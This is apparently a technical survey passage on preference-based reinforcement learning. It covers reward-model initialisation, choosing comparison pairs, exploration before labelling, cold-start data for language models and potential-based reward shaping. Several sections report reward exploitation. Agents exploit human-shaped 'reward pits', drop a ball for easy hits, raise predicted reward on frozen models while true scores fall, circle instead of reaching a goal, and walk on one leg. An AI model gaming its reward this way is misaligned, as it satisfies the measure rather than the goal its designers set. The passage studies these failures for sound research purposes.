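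Until those labels arrive, the policy's progress depends partly on the reward network's random initial weights. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* shows this on small grids where an agent must travel from the top left corner to the bottom right. Standard methods draw the weights uniformly at random, but the resulting rewards are uneven, with peaks in arbitrary places. When a peak lay towards the goal, the agent did much better than otherwise. The synthetic teacher in these experiments judged clips by distance from the goal, so it could rank almost any pair. The initial weights can therefore affect the result even when ties are rare.

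The paper's remedy requires no human labels. The agent first explores for 15 episodes, and the experimenters then train the reward model to output the same non-zero constant, such as 0.4, for every state it visited. Learning from comparisons begins only after that. On a 7-by-7 grid, this gave higher returns than four other initialisation methods, and its results varied less between runs than those of every method except setting all weights to zero. Zero weights also give a uniform reward, but the agent performed poorly, probably because such a network passes no useful gradient back to its inner layers. The evidence comes from two tiny grids, with results averaged over three runs. Rescaling would also work against the remedy by magnifying any small differences that remained.

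### Atari games with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tested how far comparisons alone could take an agent in nine Atari games. Six of the games had appeared in the 2017 study. The experimenters added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents rarely do well in them without demonstrations. A value-based agent trained for 50 million steps on each game without access to its score, which the experimenters blacked out on the screen. In most runs a synthetic teacher made the comparisons. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, including 500 before the main training began, and reduced schedules had 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. The study compared four ways of training:

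- Comparisons alone.
- Imitation alone, using between three and nine episodes recorded by an expert player.
- Imitation followed by comparisons, so that even the first clips showed some competent play.
- The same with automatic labels. The program paired each early clip with a random clip from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better, which produced up to 1,000 extra labels without any human work.

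With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help in Hero. Demonstrations made a large difference in all three games. They also helped in Q\*bert, where an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels outscored one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

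| Game | Average score in the demonstrations | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |

The last column comes from earlier work by other researchers, in which the agent received the game's reward at every step. In the comparison runs, labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

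The automatic labels mattered most where ties were common. In Private Eye, adding ordinary comparisons to imitation made performance much worse, but adding automatic labels as well restored it, probably because automatic labels are never ties. Some of them must be wrong, since even an expert spends time walking through empty rooms, but on average they train the reward model to favour competent play. They help only if the demonstrations are good. In Breakout the automatic labels hurt performance because the demonstrator never used the game's best strategy. In Enduro, where the agent easily beat the demonstrator, the demonstrations were harmful.

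These failures do not show that comparisons are worse than an ordinary reward. The synthetic teacher saw only the game's reward, so it had to declare a tie whenever neither clip scored. The reward model therefore learned from a signal no less sparse than the game's reward. The learning algorithm also affects how soon the agent produces clips worth comparing. With about 3,300 synthetic labels in Enduro, the 2017 policy-gradient agent scored 0, while the 2018 value-based agent scored 1,400 without demonstrations.

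### Human shaping and frozen reward models

A person could in principle do better than the synthetic teacher by rewarding progress that the game's score ignores, as human raters did in Enduro in 2017. Ibarz and colleagues also tried human labels, in runs that used demonstrations. The human labels worked better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

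People preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These preferences created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration. For example, if people prefer clips in which a character walks towards a door, a model that sees only the screen may learn to reward being near the door, and the agent can then earn more by standing there than by going through it. In Montezuma's Revenge, people also penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit at the restart. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were also mistaken, which did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most games.

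The difficulty remained even when agents started with a trained reward model. The experimenters took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside the model, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its predicted reward kept rising while its true score fell. This is an example of *reward exploitation*, in which an agent scores well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

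A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have compared, and a new agent can find states that the earlier agent never visited. When labelling continued during training, the teacher could mark an exploit as bad once it appeared in the clips. The agent's score sometimes dropped for a while, but Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. A reward model therefore needs informative comparisons early on, and more of them as the policy changes.

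### Choosing pairs and learning from few labels

Most random pairs provide little information, so one remedy is to choose pairs more carefully. *SENIOR* (2025) distinguishes three common approaches: picking clips on which several reward models disagree, clips whose states are far apart, or clips from the policy's most recent behaviour.

At first, disagreement among reward models is a poor basis for choosing which pairs people compare, because untrained models differ only in their random weights. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method was no better than choosing pairs at random, and that it slowed updates to the reward model. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) also reports that the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical to people. In its experiments, people could skip such pairs, and more pairs were chosen at random. With real human feedback,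 PEBBLE, a widely used method that begins with unsupervised exploration, never learned to close a simulated window.

Many systems therefore begin with random pairs or clips and switch to a more sophisticated selection rule later. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which asks for reward values instead of comparisons, starts with 64 labels chosen uniformly at random. Raising that number to 200 or 400 barely changed the total feedback required, though 64 did slightly better. Some methods can work without initial labels. The method in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still outperformed the alternatives without the initial dataset.

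Another approach favours pairs that people can tell apart. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a network to place clips far apart if people can easily rank them and close together if people skip the pair. The system then asks mostly about pairs that are far apart. In a test with a simulated teacher that skipped many similar pairs, the method succeeded at turning a dial 79% of the time, against 17% for a standard reward model. On a hammering task it succeeded only 29% of the time, against 72% for an agent with the true reward. All these experiments used a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so the system never had to produce a useful clip itself.

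Any method of choosing pairs can select only from the clips that exist. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* makes the same point about its own theory. If the available data leave out features of the environment that the best policy depends on, no choice of labels can recover them.

When a person prefers one of two clips, the standard loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the clips' predicted total rewards, no matter how large the gap gets. A reward model trained on few labels can therefore become extremely confident about them and generalise badly. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) replaces the label's 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. The loss is then lowest at a gap of ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Tasks with fewer labels benefited from a larger ε.

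The method also keeps the policy from relying on value estimates for actions it has rarely tried. With 100 synthetic labels, the policy opened a simulated window in 65% of attempts, compared with 50% without the limit on the gap and 10% without either change. People also taught simulated robots four new skills, including a backflip, with 50 comparisons each. These label counts are small, but the main experiments began with unsupervised exploration, so the first clips did not come from a purely random policy.

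### Producing clips worth comparing

Recent work also tries to change the behaviour the clips come from. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue that a single policy trained on the current reward model produces increasingly similar clips. They train a population of policies that share one reward model. One policy, the anchor, maximises only the learned reward. The others also earn a bonus for visiting states that identify which policy is acting, but only while their predicted return stays above a set fraction of the anchor's.

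A population is not enough by itself. When the experimenters removed the bonus and gave each policy its own reward model, the models soon became so similar that the system behaved much like one with a single policy. With the bonus, the clips were easier to distinguish, and the method coped better with a simulated teacher that gave inconsistent answers about similar clips. *DAPPER* (2025) instead gets variety by training a new policy from scratch each time it updates the reward model. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves performance guarantees for an algorithm that combines randomised exploration with a statistical method for choosing informative pairs.

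Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, address the cold start most directly. Their system starts with no recorded behaviour, no demonstrations and no pretrained models. It learns three things at once: a reward model, a *dynamics model* that predicts the next state, and a value function. For each it trains several networks, and it treats disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. Before every action it imagines 512 possible sequences, usually seven steps long, and improves them over six rounds. It scores each sequence by

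$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\bar Q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^Q_H\big)$$

where *H* is the number of steps, $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward and $\bar Q_H$ is the average predicted value of what follows. Each σ is the uncertainty of one kind of model, for reward (*r*), dynamics (*d*) or value (*Q*), and the λs determine how much it counts. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Uncertainty adds to the score, so the agent seeks out situations that its models cannot yet predict. Once the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

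The system also chooses its own pairs. It scores each candidate pair by adding the models' average predicted probability that the first clip is better to their disagreement about that probability, and it asks about the pairs with the highest scores. This favours pairs with a clear expected winner as well as pairs about which the models are unsure.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, with between 500 and 10,000 synthetic labels per task. Averaged over the whole of training, UBP2 succeeded in 76.1% of attempts, compared with 60.8% to 62.6% for three other methods. One of the three was a version of UBP2 that did not use uncertainty, and the full system's largest lead over it was in sweeping an object into a hole, where it averaged 36.4% against 1.1%. On hammering, UBP2 reached only 29.9% with 10,000 labels. Methods without a dynamics model did better in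 a separate running task where the agent worked from camera images.

The synthetic teacher made these tasks easier to learn than they would be with human teachers. It ranked clips by the tasks' built-in rewards, which give credit for partial progress, so it could choose between two failures that a person might call a tie. The results show that seeking uncertainty speeds up learning from such a teacher, but they don't show whether it would work when nearly every answer is a tie.

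Removing parts of the system gives some indication of why it works:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for dynamics uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Without its method of choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| Without any of the four | 62.6% |

The reduced versions had five runs per task, and results on the harder tasks varied widely, so the smallest differences may be chance. Still, the bonus for uncertainty about the reward seems to have contributed much less than the bonus for uncertainty about the environment. That would make sense in a cold start, because a reward model improves only when it gets an informative label, whereas a dynamics model can learn from every step the agent takes. Uncertainty about the environment can therefore lead the agent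 to new behaviour even while every comparison is a tie.

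## Starting from better behaviour instead of random actions

Designers can shorten a cold start by improving the policy's behaviour before its main training begins. Expert demonstrations did this in the hardest Atari games, but many tasks have no recorded demonstrations. The alternatives include letting the agent explore without a task, training the reward model on recordings of failure and, for language models, supplying worked solutions. An auxiliary reward adds complications, so it is hardly worth using if one of these methods would help as much.

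### Exploration before the first comparison

A random policy gives people little to compare. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, therefore let the agent explore by itself before anyone sees a clip. During this phase it earns a reward only for novelty, meaning for reaching states unlike those it has already stored:

$$r(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $s^{(k)}$ is the *k*-th nearest stored state. A robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and the formula uses the straight-line distance between two such lists.

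Suppose the state is a single position, *k* is 3, and the agent has stored the positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. A new state at 0.15 is 0.15 away from its third-nearest neighbour, so its reward is ln 0.15 ≈ −1.90. For a state at 2, the distance is 1.8 and the reward is 0.59. If the reward used the nearest neighbour instead of the third, one visit to a region would remove most of the reward for going back. A state at 1.05 is only 0.05 from the stored position 1, but its reward is still −0.16 because its third-nearest neighbour is 0.85 away. The average log distance over many states estimates the entropy of the agent's visits, which measures how widely they spread.

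The whole procedure has four steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps with the novelty reward alone.
2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and three reward models learn from the answers.
3. The program uses the updated reward models to recompute the reward of every step in the agent's memory.
4. The agent trains on old and new experience to maximise the learned reward. In the locomotion tasks it takes 20,000 steps before the procedure returns to step 2.

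The third step, relabelling, is necessary because the learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a value network alongside the policy and reuses stored experience many times. Without relabelling, experience from early in training would keep the rewards that a nearly untrained reward model gave it, and the value network would learn from a mixture of outdated rewards. The 2017 preference study avoided this problem by using algorithms that discard old experience. Relabelling also makes better use of scarce labels, since one informative comparison can change the rewards for everything the agent has done so far, including its exploration.

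### The comparison with Preference PPO

Lee, Smith and Abbeel compared their method, PEBBLE, with Preference PPO, their own version of the 2017 system that uses PPO as its learning algorithm. They tested both on three simulated robots: a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged walker. PEBBLE received at most 1,400 labels per task, and with 1,400 it performed as well as SAC did with the true reward. Preference PPO received up to 2,100 but did not match PPO with the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six robot-arm tasks, but with 2,500 to 50,000 labels.

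Exploration accounts for only part of this advantage, because the two systems also differ in their learning algorithms and in how they choose pairs. Adding the same exploration phase to Preference PPO improved its results with both walking robots. In an ablation on Quadruped with 1,400 labels, relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration made learning faster and the final policy better.

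All these results used a synthetic teacher which, as with UBP2, could choose between failures that a person might call a tie. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) found that a random policy on the cheetah task earned less than 0.007 out of a possible 1 at every step. A 50-step clip therefore totals less than 0.35, and the synthetic teacher can prefer one clip to another because of a difference of a few thousandths.

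The researchers themselves taught four behaviours by comparing one-second clips, which took at most an hour of their time. A cart learned to swing a pole and a one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, with 50 comparisons each. A quadruped learned to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons. A two-legged walker learned to use both legs with another 200. This corrected a case of reward exploitation, in which the walker, trained on the task's hand-written reward, had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. The researchers did not report how well the same labels would have worked without exploration.

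### Losing the head start at the hand-over

The agent can lose what it gained from exploration as soon as it starts training on the learned reward. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, traced this to PEBBLE's transition between phases, which keeps the policy from exploration but replaces the value network with a new one. The new network learns from a reward model that has been trained on only a few comparisons, and the policy then follows the network's poor estimates. When 30% of the labels were wrong, performance fell sharply at this transition on both walking tasks.

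To fix this, they also train the reward model during exploration to predict the novelty reward. They first subtract the mean from that reward, divide by three standard deviations and clip to between −1 and 1, because the reward model's outputs must lie in that range. The policy, value network and reward model are then consistent with one another when they carry over into the next phase. At first the agent keeps exploring, and the comparisons gradually replace novelty with the real goal. The initial reward is uneven, like that of an untrained model, but its peaks are in rarely visited places instead of arbitrary ones.

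RIME also filters the labels. It ignores a label if the reward model assigns it a low probability, and reverses it if that probability is below about 1 in 1,000. Cheng and colleagues tested the warm start and the filter separately. Walker is scored from 0 to 1,000, and the button task by success rate.

| Version | Walker, 10% wrong labels | Walker, 30% wrong | Button, 10% wrong | Button, 30% wrong |
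|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PEBBLE) | 749 | 431 | 93.1% | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 821 | 483 | 92.7% | 25.8% |
| Filter only | 688 | 457 | 97.2% | 64.7% |
| Both | 909 | 741 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

The warm start helped little by itself. It added 72 and 52 points on Walker, less than the typical spread between runs, and made almost no difference on the button task. It seems to help mainly by supporting the filter, which cannot assess labels reliably with an untrained model. It also helped more when labels were scarce. Walker had 500 or 1,000 labels, while the button task had 10,000 or 20,000. With correct labels, the full method still scored 959 on Walker to PEBBLE's 877, so the hand-over may hurt performance even when the teacher makes no mistakes.

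Five students with no background in robotics also taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip using 100 comparisons. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from these labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

### Labelling failures as failures

A random policy almost always behaves poorly, so a designer can label its behaviour as poor without asking a teacher. Muslimani and Taylor record 50,000 steps of random behaviour, label every step with the lowest possible reward, which is 0 in these tasks, and train the reward model to reproduce those labels. They also add the steps to the agent's memory. The agent then acts and trains for a while before the first comparison, so that the teacher sees clips other than the original random ones.

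They added this pretraining to four preference-based methods, including PEBBLE, and tested each on nine tasks with a synthetic teacher. In 23 of the 36 combinations it significantly improved either the final performance or the speed of learning, and in none did it do significant harm. One of the 23 looks doubtful. On unlocking a door, the method RUNE improved from 26% to 36%, but the margins of error were 23 and 39 points. The effect on PEBBLE was often large:

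| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with pretraining on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammering | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

The cheetah learned significantly faster, but its final scores did not differ significantly. The unmodified methods also received the recorded steps, so extra experience alone cannot explain the gains. The extra experience may even have made those methods worse, if some of their few comparisons used clips of random actions.

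In ablations on the Walker task, putting the zero-labelled steps in the agent's memory without pretraining the reward model gave a final score of 104, about a quarter of the full method's. Pretraining on random numbers instead of real states also did worse than the full method, as did setting the reward model's weights to zero. Reducing the recording from 50,000 steps to 15,000 made little difference, but 5,000 was too few. In the cheetah task, the method failed when the recording came from a fully trained agent, because the reward model then learned to give good behaviour a reward of 0. Designers therefore need to know that their recordings show bad behaviour, which is easy with a random policy and harder with recordings from elsewhere.

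Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, who gave 40 or 48 comparisons per run on two pole-balancing tasks. Pretraining on failures significantly improved performance on both tasks. They told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if the agent did badly in both clips. This turns many would-be ties into preferences, much as a synthetic teacher does, and is an easy remedy wherever designers can describe partial progress in words.

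Such studies are fairly rare. In the same paper's survey of 45 works on preference learning, fewer than half had tested their method on people other than the researchers. The survey wrongly counts *RIME* among the works that had not, although it was tested with five students, so the true share is about half.

### Novelty is not progress

The novelty reward contains no information about the task. In the corridor, seeking novelty leads to the goal because the goal is the cell farthest from the start, but most robots have far more ways to do something new than something useful. A state with ten variables, each divided into ten ranges, has ten billion possible combinations, and 10,000 steps of exploration can reach at most one in a million of them. A robot lying on its back can keep finding new leg positions without ever standing up.

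Muslimani and Taylor's settings reflect this. In six of their nine tasks, they gave steps from PEBBLE's exploration phase the same minimum reward as random steps. PEBBLE also explored first in the drawer and hammering tasks in the table above, and still scored low. The ablation in which exploration helped used Quadruped, where the robot mostly has to learn to move about, so it is probably a best case for exploration.

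More varied clips are easier to tell apart but not necessarily easier to rank. If only one clip in 1,000 contains anything of value even after exploration, nearly every comparison will end in a tie.

### Worked examples for language models

Language models usually get a better start from supervised training on worked examples, often called cold-start data. This training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of an example, given the preceding text. Raising the success rate from near zero to 10% is enough to eliminate most of the GRPO groups in which every attempt fails.

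For systems that search the web and report what they find, each supervised example is a complete attempt, with a plan, correctly formatted tool calls, a reading of the results and an answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* describes the supervised stage as teaching the model the format and order of steps, leaving reinforcement learning to improve its decisions. About half of the papers in that survey skip this stage, but those that use it report steadier early training and faster learning. WebSailor, a web-browsing agent whose tasks rarely yield reward early in training, reached much higher final performance with a modest supervised stage than with reinforcement learning alone. Researchers have not settled how long the stage should last.

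Supervised training can also damage abilities that the examples do not cover. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, to write image captions. A caption earned a reward only if a second model judged it very close in meaning to a reference caption. The table gives scores for CIDEr, which measures how closely captions match those written by people, and MME, which tests general visual understanding.

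| Training | Captions (CIDEr) | General ability (MME) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 2,333 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.32 | 2,316 |
| Supervised only | 1.02 | 735 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 901 |
| Reinforcement learning, with the reference caption added to all-fail groups | 1.01 | 2,301 |

The supervised stage improved the captions, but the reinforcement learning that followed did not improve them further. The same happened on a geometry task and a chest X-ray task. The loss of general ability varied a lot between tasks. On the geometry task, adding the supervised stage lowered the MME score only from 2,321 to 2,199.

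The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which uses a reference answer only when the model fails. The model writes a group of five answers to each question. If all five earn 0, the program replaces one with the reference answer and gives it a reward of 1. The GRPO formula then gives the reference an advantage of 2 and each of the other four −0.5, so the update pushes the model towards the reference. As the model improves, groups in which every answer fails become rarer, so the imitation fades out. Adding the reference to every group produced equally good captions but a lower MME score (2,210). The method suits captioning particularly well because the reward measures closeness to the reference. Yan and colleagues did not test it on long chains of reasoning.

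### Supplying part of the solution

Another way to use a worked solution is to give the model the first part of the solution, called a prefix, and let the model finish. In the 21-cell corridor, a random agent has about one chance in a million of making 20 correct moves. If the designer supplies the first 19, the agent succeeds half the time and learns what to do in cell 19. The designer can then supply 18 moves, and so on back to the start.

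*Max Out GRPO Signal* applies this to mathematics and adjusts the length of the prefix during training. It targets a success rate of 50%, at which the rewards within a group vary most. Every ten updates, the program shortens the prefixes if the recent success rate is above the target and lengthens them if it is below. Harder problems get somewhat longer prefixes than easier ones. Over the last fifth of training, the program shortens all prefixes to zero, so that the model practises solving whole problems. The updates reinforce only the text the model wrote itself, not the supplied prefix.

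The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on about 6,800 hard problems. Every method used the same training compute, not counting some initial measurements of difficulty, and the trained models were tested on new problems without prefixes.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Supervised examples, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Prefixes of fixed length | 36.2% |
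| Prefixes that shrink on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
| Prefixes adjusted towards 50% success | 48.2% |

The supervised start scored only three points higher than plain GRPO, which is within the margin of error. Adjusting the prefixes helped more than adding them did. A fixed prefix length suits the model only for a while, because as the model improves, many problems become too easy while some remain too hard to solve.

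The ablations support this explanation. Using the same prefix fraction for every problem reduced the result from 48.2% to 45.3%, and never phasing the prefixes out reduced it to 44.8%. A target of 12.5% success gave 41.9% and a target of 87.5% gave 43.8%, while the results for targets between 37.5% and 62.5% were statistically indistinguishable. Most of these variants were run only once. Smaller models gained more. A 0.6-billion-parameter model rose from 19.6% with GRPO to 41.8%, and a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 54.9% to 64.1%.

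The 1.7-billion-parameter model still could not solve most of the training problems it had failed in all 16 attempts beforehand. It later solved about 17% of them on a single attempt and 22% within 16 attempts. A prefix cannot help if the model cannot follow the reasoning or finish it.

The method also needs a reliable way to check answers and a reference solution for every problem. In this experiment, the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that could already solve the problems. Supervised cold-start data often comes from such models too. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise users' preferences. They had other language models write, check and merge 540,000 examples for the supervised stage, nearly five times as many as the 112,000 they used for reinforcement learning.

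If no person or model has solved a problem, the model being trained has no solution to imitate and no prefix of one to start from. Easier problems of the same kind can sometimes substitute for the missing solution, as they did in the zero-reward study with star-shaped graphs.

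## Which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

Designers who have no worked solutions or easier problems to offer can still speed up learning by rewarding the agent for partial progress, which is called *reward shaping*. The agent then maximises the sum of the original and added rewards, and the behaviour that achieves this may no longer be the one the designer wanted.

### Rewards for going in circles

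In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, simplifies the problem to a path of four positions that leads to a goal. Each step along the path gives a reward of −1, and the final step into the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for every step forward along the path, so a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Walking straight to the goal earns 106. Stepping forward and back earns 1 per round trip, so after 107 round trips the agent has earned more than it would have by finishing, and it can keep going forever.

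The agent gains reward by looping because it gets the bonus each time it approaches the goal again but never loses the bonus when it moves away. If each step away also subtracted an extra 3, a round trip would lose 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

### The potential rule and its proof

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this bookkeeping into a general rule. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it earns its usual reward plus

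$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ must be the same discount factor that the agent uses for its returns. The agent receives the potential of each state on arrival and pays it back on leaving.

Over an episode of *N* steps, these payments cancel. Writing $r_t$ for the original reward at step *t*, the shaped return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

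because each state between the first and the last contributes its potential once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, discounted equally. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the term for the last state shrinks to zero. What remains is the original return minus Φ(*s*₀), and the agent cannot influence the state it starts in. The same sum works from any later state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*). The best action therefore stays the best. Klassen points out that this holds for the value of any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original one.

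In the eleven-cell corridor, let the potential be the cell number divided by 10, except in cell 10, where the episode ends and the potential is 0. With γ = 0.9, some of the rewards are:

| Move | Original reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cell 5 to 6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cell 6 to 5 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Cell 8 to 9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cell 9 to 10 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.10 |

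Going from cell 5 to cell 6 and back now loses 0.095 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing by repeating this loop. An agent that walks straight down the corridor collects about 0.35 in discounted shaping rewards over the first nine steps and loses the same amount on the tenth, so its return is 0.39, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless one assumes more about how the environment works. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) assumes that the environment is deterministic and proves that a reward of another form then preserves the optimum.

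### Where the episode ends

When episodes are finite, the term γ^*N* Φ(*s_N*) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts next to both, in a state with potential 0. With γ = 0.9, shaping raises the return from the first exit to 900 and from the second to 109, so the agent learns to take the exit with no reward. The same happens for any γ above about 0.1.

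Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero when an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out, restores the guarantee. A state where time runs out in one episode keeps its ordinary potential in other episodes, when the agent only passes through it. Removing the shaping reward from the final step is not enough, because the agent would keep whatever potential it had built up before that step.

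Because the potential must be zero at the end, this shaping doesn't help with cold starts under GRPO, which gives each attempt a single score. Suppose one attempt in the ten-step corridor runs out of time in cell 8 and another in cell 0. With the potential set to zero at the time-out, both have a shaped return of 0, so the pair gives GRPO no training signal. More generally, all answers to one question start from the same state, so shaping that obeys the rule changes their total scores by the same amount, and subtracting the group average removes the change.

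Shaping does not overcome the cold start in REINFORCE either. REINFORCE uses the return from each step onwards, which shaping lowers by Φ(*s*). This is the same as adding Φ(*s*) to the baseline, which does not change the expected update, so the update is still almost zero for a policy that almost never succeeds.

If the designer instead lets the agent keep its potential at a time-out, the attempt that ended in cell 8 scores 0.28 and the other 0, so the policy can learn from the difference. In the corridor, reaching the goal is still the best outcome, because it earns 0.39 and the best possible time-out earns only 0.31. But the guarantee no longer holds, and in Grześ's example the agent would choose the wrong exit. The partial credit that roughly tripled a video model's success on FlowFree puzzles also ranked failed attempts at the same puzzle, which shaping cannot do if the final potential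 is set to zero. For methods that score whole attempts, a designer must therefore choose between the guarantee and a reward that can rank failed attempts.

### A different starting guess

Value-based methods can gain from shaping because they update an action's value after every step rather than at the end of the episode. In the corridor, the first move from cell 0 to cell 1 earns a reward of 0.09, which immediately raises the value of "right".

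*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) clarified how this helps. The paper compares two agents that learn Q-values from the same experience. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(*s*) added to its estimate for every action in state *s*. When the first agent updates an estimate, the shaping reward contributes γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). The second agent's update includes the same two terms because they are already in its starting estimates for the next and current states. The two agents therefore make identical changes to their Q-values after every step.

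The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state, as nearly all common methods do, because adding Φ(*s*) to the value of every action in a state does not affect the comparison. With a small table of states, a designer can therefore skip the shaping rewards and fill in better starting values. This is harder with a neural network, because its estimates for different states are not separate entries that a designer can set by hand.

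The equivalence also explains why the guarantee doesn't cover learning speed. A potential is a first guess at the value of each state, and the agent needs time to unlearn a bad guess. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. In a deterministic environment, starting values that are too high keep that time polynomial, because trying an action lowers its estimated value and the agent moves on to others.

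### When a perfect potential fails

An agent can do badly even when the potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. That potential would seem ideal, because every optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025), an agent with this potential was trained on a 25-by-25 grid with a reward only at the goal. It learned quickly if all its Q-values started at 0, but if they started at −1 or at 1, it had not found the best route after 100,000 steps.

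Starting values of −1 are below the shaped rewards, so almost any action looks better once the agent has tried it, and the agent repeats whichever action it tried first. With a starting value of 1, every action looks worse after a trial, so the agent has to try all the alternatives in each state several times.

Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This changes each ordinary shaping reward by the same amount and can cancel the mismatch. On a grid with a simpler potential, based on distance to the goal, only the constant that matched the starting values led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. Adding a constant also helped a neural network in Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to escape a valley and every step gives a reward of −1. The network solved the task reliably with only two of the tested settings, and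 it did better with the one that offset the step penalty.

The final potential has to stay at zero, so adding a large constant to the other potentials creates a large reward or penalty for ending the episode in any state. When every step on the grid carried a penalty of 1, some runs got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had run out of time.

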